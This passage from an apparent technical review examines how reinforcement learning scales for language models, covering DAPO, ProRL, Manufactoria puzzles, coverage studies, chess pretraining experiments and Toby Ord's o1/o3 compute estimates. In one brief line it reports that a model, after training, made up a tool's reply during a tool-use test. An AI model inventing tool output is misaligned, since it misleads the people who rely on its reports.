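Their results also suggest that reasoning can be improved in ways that checking answers can't achieve. When they repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once every answer in a group is right, GRPO has no signal left for improving the reasoning. A developer would need harder problems or a way to score the reasoning steps.

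### Longer training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they tested were too short and too narrow. NVIDIA developed Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) to test this. According to *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tasks from five domains, for 2,000 steps in the first version and 3,000 in the second.

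Long training runs tend to make a model's attempts too alike, which leaves it with little to learn from. ProRL loosens the upper limit on probability changes, as DAPO does, and drops problems where all attempts succeed or all fail. It also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and replaces that copy with the current model every 200 to 500 steps. These resets may matter a good deal, since Yue and colleagues got much lower coverage at 128 attempts when they used a drift penalty without them.

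NVIDIA's ProRL team reports that pass@1 and pass@k both kept rising over thousands of training steps, and that the trained model had strong pass rates on some tasks the base model had always failed. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) say in *RL Grokking Recipe* that the improvement came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team also acknowledged some loss of coverage.

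ProRL is evidence that a fall in coverage isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show what long training would do for a large model, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters has many gaps to fill. This one had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the abilities that RL brought out may have come from that model. NVIDIA also cites the model's reduced overlap with the wording of pretraining data as a sign of originality, but a model can solve a problem in a familiar way using different words.

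### Partial credit on tasks the model had failed

Sun and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the solutions, so pretraining can't have included programs in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept tapes containing a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000.

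Plain GRPO made no progress, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no signal. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. A failed program that passes six tests out of ten scores higher than one that passes three, so the model can learn from the difference. With partial credit alone, improvement stopped after about 100 steps, and the model produced hardly any complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%. They call the jump "grokking", a term for abrupt learning after a long plateau.

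Rare successes could explain the plateau. Each step involved 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in a thousand would produce a correct program in about half of the steps. Each correct program makes the next one slightly more likely, so growth is slow at first and then speeds up.

Changing the reward to give partial credit took the same model from 0% to 100% on the same puzzles. Partial credit is a known method, so this gain counts toward the headroom of known methods. The base model might still have written a correct program once in a million attempts, in which case RL only made an old ability reliable, and no finite number of attempts can rule this out. But this possibility hardly matters for headroom, because nobody could have found or used a success that rare.

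Partial credit and warm-up puzzles don't always unlock a task. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model's partial-credit score rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never found a complete solution. Warm-up puzzles about recognising patterns prepared the model for the colour-sequence family, but puzzles of similar difficulty about reading colours as numbers didn't. A developer who wants to unlock a task in this way needs either a check that can grade partial success or a suitable set of easier tasks, and neither is available for many kinds of work.

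Sun and colleagues also tested how far a new skill extends, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on basic versions, the model solved 70% to 85% of new basic problems, 15% to 50% of medium ones, and less than 10% of hard ones. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had learned separately, such as handling a rotating box and a moving box, up from almost none before. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of solution. Learning a skill therefore made similar problems solvable, but less similar ones would need their own training.

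### Why coverage goes both ways

Cheng and colleagues found both rising and falling coverage in a single study. Besides the two Qwen3-14B runs that they used to test scaling laws, they trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. They then drew 1,024 attempts at every test problem. These are the results for Qwen:

| Benchmark | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: maths RL | Pass@1: maths and code RL | Pass@1024: base | Pass@1024: maths RL | Pass@1024: maths and code RL |
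|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Gemma's coverage fell on all three mathematics sets. On BoxNet, its coverage rose from 16% to 30%, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

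Some of these changes are too small to interpret. Each AIME has 30 questions, and mathematics training changed Qwen's coverage by only two questions in each year. On the 2024 exam, the base model solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the RL model solved neither. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.29%, so the RL model may still be able to solve both. Cheng and colleagues' significance test gives p = 0.5 for each exam.

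The programming results include a clearer loss. On one problem, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts by sorting the numbers first, which is fast. After training on mathematics and code, every program the model wrote for this problem ran out of time. On another problem, the model went from no successes to 74 after training. So RL can make a good method less likely as well as more likely, and the coverage score can hardly change even when success rates on individual problems rise and fall sharply.

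Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods Qwen used before and after RL training on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 responses from each version and had a language model group them by the main idea behind the solution. The average number of different ideas per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL responses used an idea that didn't appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search, which is much faster.

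The 12.7% is an upper estimate of how much was new, because 16 responses are a small sample. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some methods missing from the first.

Their explanation is that a model first selects a strategy and then carries it out, and that RL mainly changes the selection. When training makes a strategy more likely on one problem, it also becomes more likely on other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In their mathematical model, the probability of strategy z on a new problem x′ after training is

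π(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) × ∏ᵢ [π(z|xᵢ)/π₀(z|xᵢ)]^cᵢ

Here π₀ is the probability before training, the xᵢ are the training problems, and cᵢ measures how much each one overlaps with the new problem.

A simple example has one training problem, with an overlap of 1, and two strategies, A and B. Training raises the probability of A on that problem from 10% to 90%, which multiplies A's probability by 9 and divides B's by 9. On the new problem, the base model picks A only 0.1% of the time. Applying the same factors there gives relative weights of 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 for A and 0.999/9 = 0.111 for B, so the trained model picks A 0.009/(0.009 + 0.111) = 7.5% of the time. If A always solves the new problem and B never does, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 23% to almost 100%. If training had favoured B to the same degree, that chance would have fallen to 0.3%.

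The model had both strategies from the start, so wider or narrower coverage need not mean that RL created a strategy or removed one. The change in coverage at N attempts depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in N tries, and its success rate on those is easy to raise or lower. Coverage on BoxNet probably rose so much because Qwen rarely succeeded at it to begin with, which left many problems near that success rate.

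The mathematical model behind this explanation assumes a fixed list of strategies, each with a probability above zero, so it can't represent the invention of a new one. It shows that reweighting is enough to produce the observed changes in coverage, but it doesn't rule out that something else also happened. Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria results are harder to explain with a fixed list, unless the list consists of small building blocks that the language model learned to combine.

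### Gains and losses in other subjects

The same account predicts that training on mathematics will help with some other tasks and harm others, depending on which strategies they need. Cheng and colleagues found just such a mixture, and the two models often moved in opposite directions after training on identical mathematics problems:

| Test | Qwen: before and after | Gemma: before and after |
|---|---|---|
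| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Science | 42.2% → 46.4% | 36.7% → 32.5% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Some of the losses seem easy to repair. In one ToolUse example, Qwen made the correct call after training, but then made up the tool's reply and called the tool again, so the response counted as wrong. Others are worse. Before training, Qwen correctly rejected a claim about which of two magazines came first, but afterwards it accepted the same claim.

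Supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates worked solutions, did more harm than RL outside mathematics. Gemma got worse on all 14 non-mathematics tests after training on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. But training Qwen on the same solutions raised its AIME 2024 score to 63%, well above either RL run.

Developers therefore can't count on mathematics training to improve a model at other tasks. They will need environments for many kinds of work, such as ProRL's mixture of domains, and will have to keep testing old skills while they add new ones. Adding code to the training problems improved Qwen's planning, but its tool-use score fell further, to 20.6%.

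### What reliability is worth

RL can still offer a lot even if it only makes old abilities reliable. High coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the one correct attempt among hundreds, and a person asking for legal advice or a diagnosis usually can't. Where an automatic check exists, repeated sampling works but takes a lot of compute. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average, while one that succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.1, so the training cuts the average number of attempts per solution by a factor of 45.

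The benefit is much larger for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right, and the model can't go back to fix a mistake. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes the task about once in 170,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it completes the task 35% of the time. In 1,024 attempts at the whole task, the 30% model has a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once, while the 90% model is practically certain to. By the repeated-sampling test, RL would seem to have created a new ability, although it only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

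Making a rare success common can also prepare the model for further training, because it may then occasionally solve harder problems that build on that success. In the chess experiment, RL promoted moves that had been nearly absent before. How far this process can go depends on how often the pretrained model produces something worth reinforcing and how many attempts the developer can run.

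## The chess experiment: how the pretrained model sets the return on reinforcement learning

Most studies of RL start from a finished base model whose pretraining data outsiders can't inspect. They show what RL did to that model, but not what RL would have done after more pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to play chess, and varied both the pretraining and the RL.

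Chess makes this practical because small models can play passably and records of human games are plentiful. A program can check each move exactly. A position also has only a few dozen legal moves, so researchers can compute the probability a model gives each one and see how RL changes it. They can't do this for a mathematics problem, which has too many possible solutions.

### From human games to puzzles

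Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81 and trained the models to predict the next token. To keep the later tests fair, they removed every game containing a position from the test puzzles.

The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on 33,000 puzzles with artificial reasoning traces. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several first moves and played out possible continuations. The trace listed these lines one after another, followed by the line that a verifier such as the chess engine Stockfish rated best. The models learned to list candidate lines before choosing one, so their chain of thought consists entirely of chess moves.

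The RL stage trained the models on 62,300 puzzles using GRPO with groups of eight attempts. An attempt earned the reward only if every move matched the solution. This stage covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters pretrained on different amounts of data. The test set had 1,480 other puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

### The joint law

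Most of the runs were too short to level off, so Shen and colleagues fitted the log-linear law, which approximates the middle stretch of the ScaleRL curve. Their version ties both its height and its slope to pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

C is RL compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted forms are

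f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

g(N, T) = a + b × log₁₀ T + c × log₁₀ N

Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that the gain grows linearly with pretraining tokens, but the equation they fitted uses the logarithm of the token count. When they refitted it leaving out one model size at a time, b, the coefficient for pretraining tokens, was between 0.016 and 0.019. Ten times as much pretraining data therefore adds about 1.7 points to the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute, whether the data grow from 1 billion tokens to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. If the gain were linear in tokens, the second step would add ten times as much as the first. Model size matters less, with its coefficient, c, between 0.004 and 0.014.

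Shen and colleagues also fitted f at other amounts of RL compute. Putting three illustrative losses into their formulas gives these scores on puzzles of the third and fourth levels of difficulty:

| Pretraining loss | Before RL | After 10¹⁸ FLOPs of RL | After 10¹⁹ | After 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6.3% | 9.1% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| 0.50 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 20.4% | 24.2% |
| 0.45 | 17.0% | 32.4% | 37.7% | 43.1% |

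A tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 2.5 points to the weakest pretrained model and 5.4 to the strongest, which also starts from a higher score.

Suppose a developer has the model with a loss of 0.50 and wants it to match the 43.1% of the model below it in the table. At 3.8 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, RL alone would need about 100,000 times as much, far beyond the range in which the law was tested. The developer could instead lower the pretraining loss, which Shen and colleagues fitted as 0.412 + A/N^0.401 + B/T^0.679, where A and B are constants. If model size and data grow in the best proportion, the part of the loss above 0.412 shrinks roughly as the fourth root of compute. Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 then takes about 30 times the pretraining compute, a large increase, but far less compute than RL alone would need.

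The law ranks base models well but is less reliable for models larger than those it was fitted to. When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the other 35, the typical error was 1.9 points. When they predicted the 680-million-parameter models from the smaller ones alone, it was 4.8 points. A tenfold increase in RL compute would add less than that to the middle model in the table.

Some of the gain from RL may also come from making up for weaknesses in the fine-tuning stage. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces left the models with a lower pass@1 than fine-tuning on the solution moves alone. The traces made the model guess the opponent's replies, and the answer was only a small part of the text it learned from. RL could therefore add less after a better fine-tuning stage.

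### Ten ceilings from one recipe

Only the 20-million-parameter models had runs that got far enough to estimate a ceiling. Shen and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to each of these ten runs. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% on the four easier levels, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. The models had the same architecture, parameter count and RL recipe but differed in how much chess they were trained on before RL.

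RL on chess puzzles reached a ceiling of 12% with the weakest of the ten models, and the same method reached almost four times that with a better one. So a ceiling measured on one base model, such as the 61% for the standard ScaleRL run, is not a ceiling for RL as a method. Raising the ceiling this way takes more pretraining compute, so much of this room for improvement is available only to developers who can afford a better base model.

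People's moves are partly unpredictable, so the pretraining loss can't fall below about 0.412 however large the model. At that loss, the law gives a score of 68% after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL. This is an extrapolation, and a small error in the 0.412 would change the score by several points. But it suggests that imitating more human games would eventually stop helping, and that further progress would need more RL or different data.

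### How to divide the compute

Shen and colleagues looked for the split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL that gave the best pass@1. When the budget is small, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. As the budget grew, the best RL share for the 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32%. When they also used the joint law to choose the model size, the best RL share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

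Pretraining returns less as the loss approaches its floor, while RL returns more because it starts from a better model, so RL's best share of compute rises. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other gains nothing. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds p points and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds r, this happens when RL's share is r/(p + r). For the model with a loss of 0.50, the fitted values give about 13.8 points for pretraining and 3.8 for RL, so RL should get 22% of the compute. At a loss of 0.45, they give 11.3 and 5.4, so RL should get 32%.

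The exact share matters little, since the predicted score hardly changes near the optimum. The shares also measure arithmetic operations, not money or time. Generating attempts and pretraining use hardware differently, so 28% of the operations could be a quite different share of the cost.

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the measure. For models above 20 million parameters, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, and using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it more. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in language models.

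### Good moves promoted, bad moves reinforced

Because Shen and colleagues could compute the probability of every legal move, they could test directly whether RL only sharpens a model's existing preferences. Pure sharpening would raise each probability to some power and rescale the results to add up to 100%, so the most likely move would gain probability and the moves would stay in the same order. With a power of 2, for example, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%.

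That describes only part of the change. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best single power accounted for 17% of the change after 750 RL steps. Even with a separate power for each position, the median share was 49%.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. In one such puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one, but RL eventually made the correct move the most likely. However, RL also more often reinforced a wrong top choice on hard puzzles while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These gains and losses partly cancel out in pass@16, which helps explain why it hardly changed.

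The threshold for "nearly absent" is 5%, and a move just below it will turn up within 16 attempts more often than not. Ordinary repeated sampling could therefore have found many of the moves that RL promoted. The experiment shows that RL can change how a model ranks moves, but not that it can find a move the model would never have produced.

The reasoning traces also improved unevenly. After RL, the models considered more and better candidate moves but didn't look further ahead, and they still rarely found continuations of more than five moves. If that persists in longer runs, puzzles that require deep calculation will remain hard even for a model that can identify every correct first move.

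### What pretraining has to supply

Pretraining loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, whereas RL needs the model to produce a good answer at least occasionally. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure closer to that need. Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the pretraining data, and π̂(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. Their coverage profile is

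Cov_N = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

with y drawn from the data. It is the chance that the model makes a response at least N times too rare, so lower is better. If a good answer has a probability of 20% in the data and 0.1% in the model, the ratio is 200. The model fails to cover that answer at N = 100 but covers it at N = 1,000.

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, where a checker picks the best of N attempts. The proof assumes that the data contain good answers. For GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. They also trained models on a graph path-finding task and found that coverage could get worse while the models' overall fit to the data kept improving. A model can lower its average loss by doing better on common text while making rare good answers less likely.

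Yet loss predicted the results in chess very well, probably because all the chess models learned from the same kind of games, so loss and coverage improved together. Loss may predict results much less well when models have learned from different data.

An experiment with language models supports this. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL at several points during pretraining. They then tried two ways of making RL work better on competition mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher both before and after RL but didn't gain more from it. Training the small model on an additional 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics made its gain from RL much larger. By the usual estimate, in which pretraining compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the larger model took four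 times as much compute as the original, while the small model with the extra data took only 1.2 times as much. Well-chosen data may therefore raise what RL can achieve using less compute than a bigger model would.

Bansal and colleagues also offer a possible reason for the flat pass@16 in chess. On school-level mathematics, RL raised pass@32 when they applied it directly to a pretrained model, but lowered it when they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first. Every chess model had gone through such fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall in a run that started from a base model.

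In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how much a model needs to have seen of a setting before RL can carry a skill over to it. They used 100-million-parameter models and artificial word problems, which let them control the pretraining data exactly. They pretrained a model on problems with long chains of arithmetic in one setting, such as a zoo, but included only two-step problems from a second setting. RL failed to carry the skill over when the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 steps.

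In another test, their models were pretrained only on problems of up to 10 steps. RL raised pass@128 on harder problems when it used problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve. On problems of up to 10 steps, it raised only pass@1.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models that reliably performed every component skill could still fail to improve with RL if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the skills made complete solutions possible, and RL then brought large gains. Zhang and colleagues' models had already seen long solutions in the first setting, which may be why they needed so little of the second.

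Many developers add a shorter stage after pretraining, called mid-training, that continues next-token prediction on selected data. This can supply what is missing without repeating all of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that, with the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems. Using only 20% of the compute for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems just beyond the model's range, but the hardest problems benefited from much more RL.

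There is less evidence from realistic tasks. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with mid-training began RL about two points ahead of one without it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and stayed ahead. The comparison covered only 20 steps and one run per model, too little to show whether mid-training increased the gain from RL.

### From chess to language

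Shen and colleagues tested their law on text by pretraining a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web text. They gave 14 versions of the model, saved from 10 billion tokens onwards, the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. As with chess, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

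This is encouraging, but it tests less than the chess experiment did. It uses only one model size, so loss falls as tokens rise, and the results can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of tokens. They also can't show how the best division of compute changes as models grow.

The numbers from chess almost certainly don't apply to language models. Chess has exact checks and a tiny vocabulary, and a player needs no knowledge of the wider world. Pretraining also lowers loss faster in chess. Shen and colleagues compare their fitted exponents for model size and data, 0.40 and 0.68, with the standard estimates for language, 0.34 and 0.28. With the best balance of size and data, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 16 times the compute in chess and about 90 times in language. Raising an RL ceiling through general pretraining could therefore take far more compute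 for a language model. For the same reason, the 20% to 28% share doesn't show that DeepSeek used too little compute for RL when it trained R1-Zero, whose RL run used 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

Work on much larger models also supports the qualitative result that RL depends on what a model learned in pretraining. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), performance on chess puzzles levelled off during RL for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the largest chess model that Shen and colleagues trained with RL. Fine-tuning the models first on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 didn't remove the plateau, and one of the two got worse. The researchers suspect that the models hadn't learned enough about chess from general text.

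Such a plateau can have causes other than missing knowledge. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), RL helped a 4-billion-parameter model on beginner and intermediate puzzles but brought either smaller gains or losses on expert ones. The researchers attribute this to unreliable reasoning traces on hard puzzles. A model can also improve at one skill while another plateaus. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a chess model's accuracy stayed on a plateau during RL, but the model made fewer illegal moves and stopped claiming checkmates that weren't there.

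## The o1 and o3 charts: what more training compute buys, and at what price

In the chess experiment, researchers could choose how much compute to give each stage of training. The companies that train the largest language models rarely publish how much compute they give each stage, but OpenAI has released a few charts that plot scores against RL compute. Toby Ord used them in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) to estimate how much compute further gains from RL would require. He concluded that a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Matching the step from one GPT generation to the next through RL alone would take about a million times more RL compute.

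### Two slopes on one exam

OpenAI published the main pair of charts in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1. Both show the model's pass@1 on AIME, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used for answering. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means log-linear growth, in which each further percentage point takes more compute than the last. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes. In a later version of his essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord cites a labelled copy to confirm that each covers about a hundredfold range of compute.

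By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. In general, a gain that takes k times as much inference compute takes about k² times as much RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute thus raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

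The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. A second chart, from the launch of o3, covers a longer range. It follows o1 over three tenfold increases in compute and o3 over one more, and the score on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. At that rate, 15.5 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 60 points would take about 7,400 times the compute. So the charts support a factor in the thousands on this exam, and the o3 chart covers almost the whole gain.

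Ord finds about the same inference slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He notes that other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. He knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI on any benchmark except AIME.

Ord therefore checks the RL slope indirectly. If o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1, it should need about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, and on OpenAI's charts it does. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This second comparison is weak evidence because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and infers a tenfold increase from the same rule that the comparison is meant to support. Successive models may also differ in their base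 model, tasks and algorithms, which could explain part of the reduction in tokens.

### From an exam score to a GPT generation

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. No published chart shows how much RL would match the gain from one of these steps, so Ord estimates this indirectly, using inference compute, and calls the result an educated guess.

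He draws on two studies of how far inference can replace training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search, to play the board game Hex. A weaker network could match a better-trained one by searching more, and the trade-off between training and search followed a simple pattern. Jones was surprised at how easily search replaced training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

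Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared several such techniques for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, they estimated that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute could replace about 100 times more training compute. Ord uses the upper figure. The whole chain looks like this:

| Step in Ord's argument | Factor | Basis |
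|---|---|---|
| Inference compute to go from 20% to 80% on AIME | 100 | Measured, with similar results on other tests |
| RL compute for the same gain | 10,000 | Rounded up from two charts, both on AIME |
| Pretraining compute in one GPT generation | 100 | Approximate history |
| Inference compute worth one GPT generation | 1,000 | Estimated from board games and older models |
| RL compute worth one GPT generation | 1,000,000 | Calculated by squaring the previous factor |

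Squaring also magnifies any error in the exchange rate between training and inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier essay by Ord, gave a wider range, with ten times more inference equivalent to about 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies the exchange rate to one for one.

A newer comparison in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* uses GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens where the larger one needed 111,300, or about 14 times as many. (MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts give about 1.2.)

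| Inference compute equal to 100 times more pretraining | Source of the assumption | RL compute for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Villalobos and Atkinson's lower figure, or one-for-one exchange | 10,000 |
| About 200 | MIRI's comparison, applied twice | About 43,000 |
| 1,000 | Ord's estimate | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | The upper end of Ord's earlier range | 100,000,000 |

All four rows are based on Ord's assumption that the RL slope is half the inference slope. If the ratio is instead 0.55, as in the o1 charts, his figure of one million falls to about 285,000.

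The exchange rate also changes with skill. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex experiment, weak players needed about 40 times more search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong players needed only about 13 times more to make up for a fortyfold cut. Near perfect play, the tradeoff disappeared. A single exchange rate is therefore unlikely to hold across a thousandfold change in compute, and the million is best treated as one point in a very wide range. A developer that already spent half of its training compute on RL could not come close to even the lowest figure in the table.

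### One bit at the end of an attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord suggests a cause for these poor returns. In pretraining, a model predicts each token and then sees the correct one, so it learns something at every token. If the model knew nothing about language, each token would give it about 16 bits of information. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A model that can already guess much of the text gains less from each token, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

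He checks this against rough figures for GPT-4. Its roughly one trillion parameters can hold about 30 trillion bits, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets the reward only after finishing an attempt, and the reward carries at most one bit of information. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, RL provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. Ord guesses that long software tasks take about a million tokens each, in which case RL would provide about three million times less information per token than pretraining.

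The reward provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. *Bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares training on the right answer with training on a right-or-wrong reward at different success rates. If the model has a 1% chance of producing the right answer, seeing that answer provides 6.6 bits, while learning only whether its own answer was right provides 0.08 bits on average. At 50%, both provide one bit.

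Ord gives several reasons to be careful with this argument. It gives only an upper limit on how much a model learns. A grade that allows partial credit can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others, because knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for that task, whereas much of pretraining goes into predicting things like the exact wording of hasty online comments.

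Ord's argument also doesn't fully explain the charts. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute to learn the same amount, its curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic chart but would be just as steep. For the slope to be shallower, RL must become less efficient as training continues. When a reader pointed this out, Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite match the shape of the curve.

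Longer attempts could explain part of the slope. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the model would then need twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain in score as it would if its attempts stayed the same length.

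Longer attempts account for some of Ord's estimate but not all of it. By his figures, RL needs six tenfold increases in compute, a factor of a million, to match two in pretraining. Longer attempts would raise those two to four, a factor of 10,000. Overfitting could flatten the curve further if developers increase compute faster than they add new tasks. Developers can address both causes by training models to keep their answers short and by building more environments.

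Ord hypothesizes that RL has worked so well despite providing so little information because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's early game-playing agents reached superhuman scores on individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If the same is true of language models, further RL will bring fewer unplanned abilities than further pretraining did. Mathematics training has had mixed effects on other skills, which only partly fits his hypothesis.

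### Why the early gains were cheap

RL was worth scaling up despite its shallow slope because developers started with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so DeepSeek could have done 27 times as much RL before it used as much compute as pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that run took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and the later training of R1 took another 80 hours on the same number. Including the later training raises the share to about 5%.

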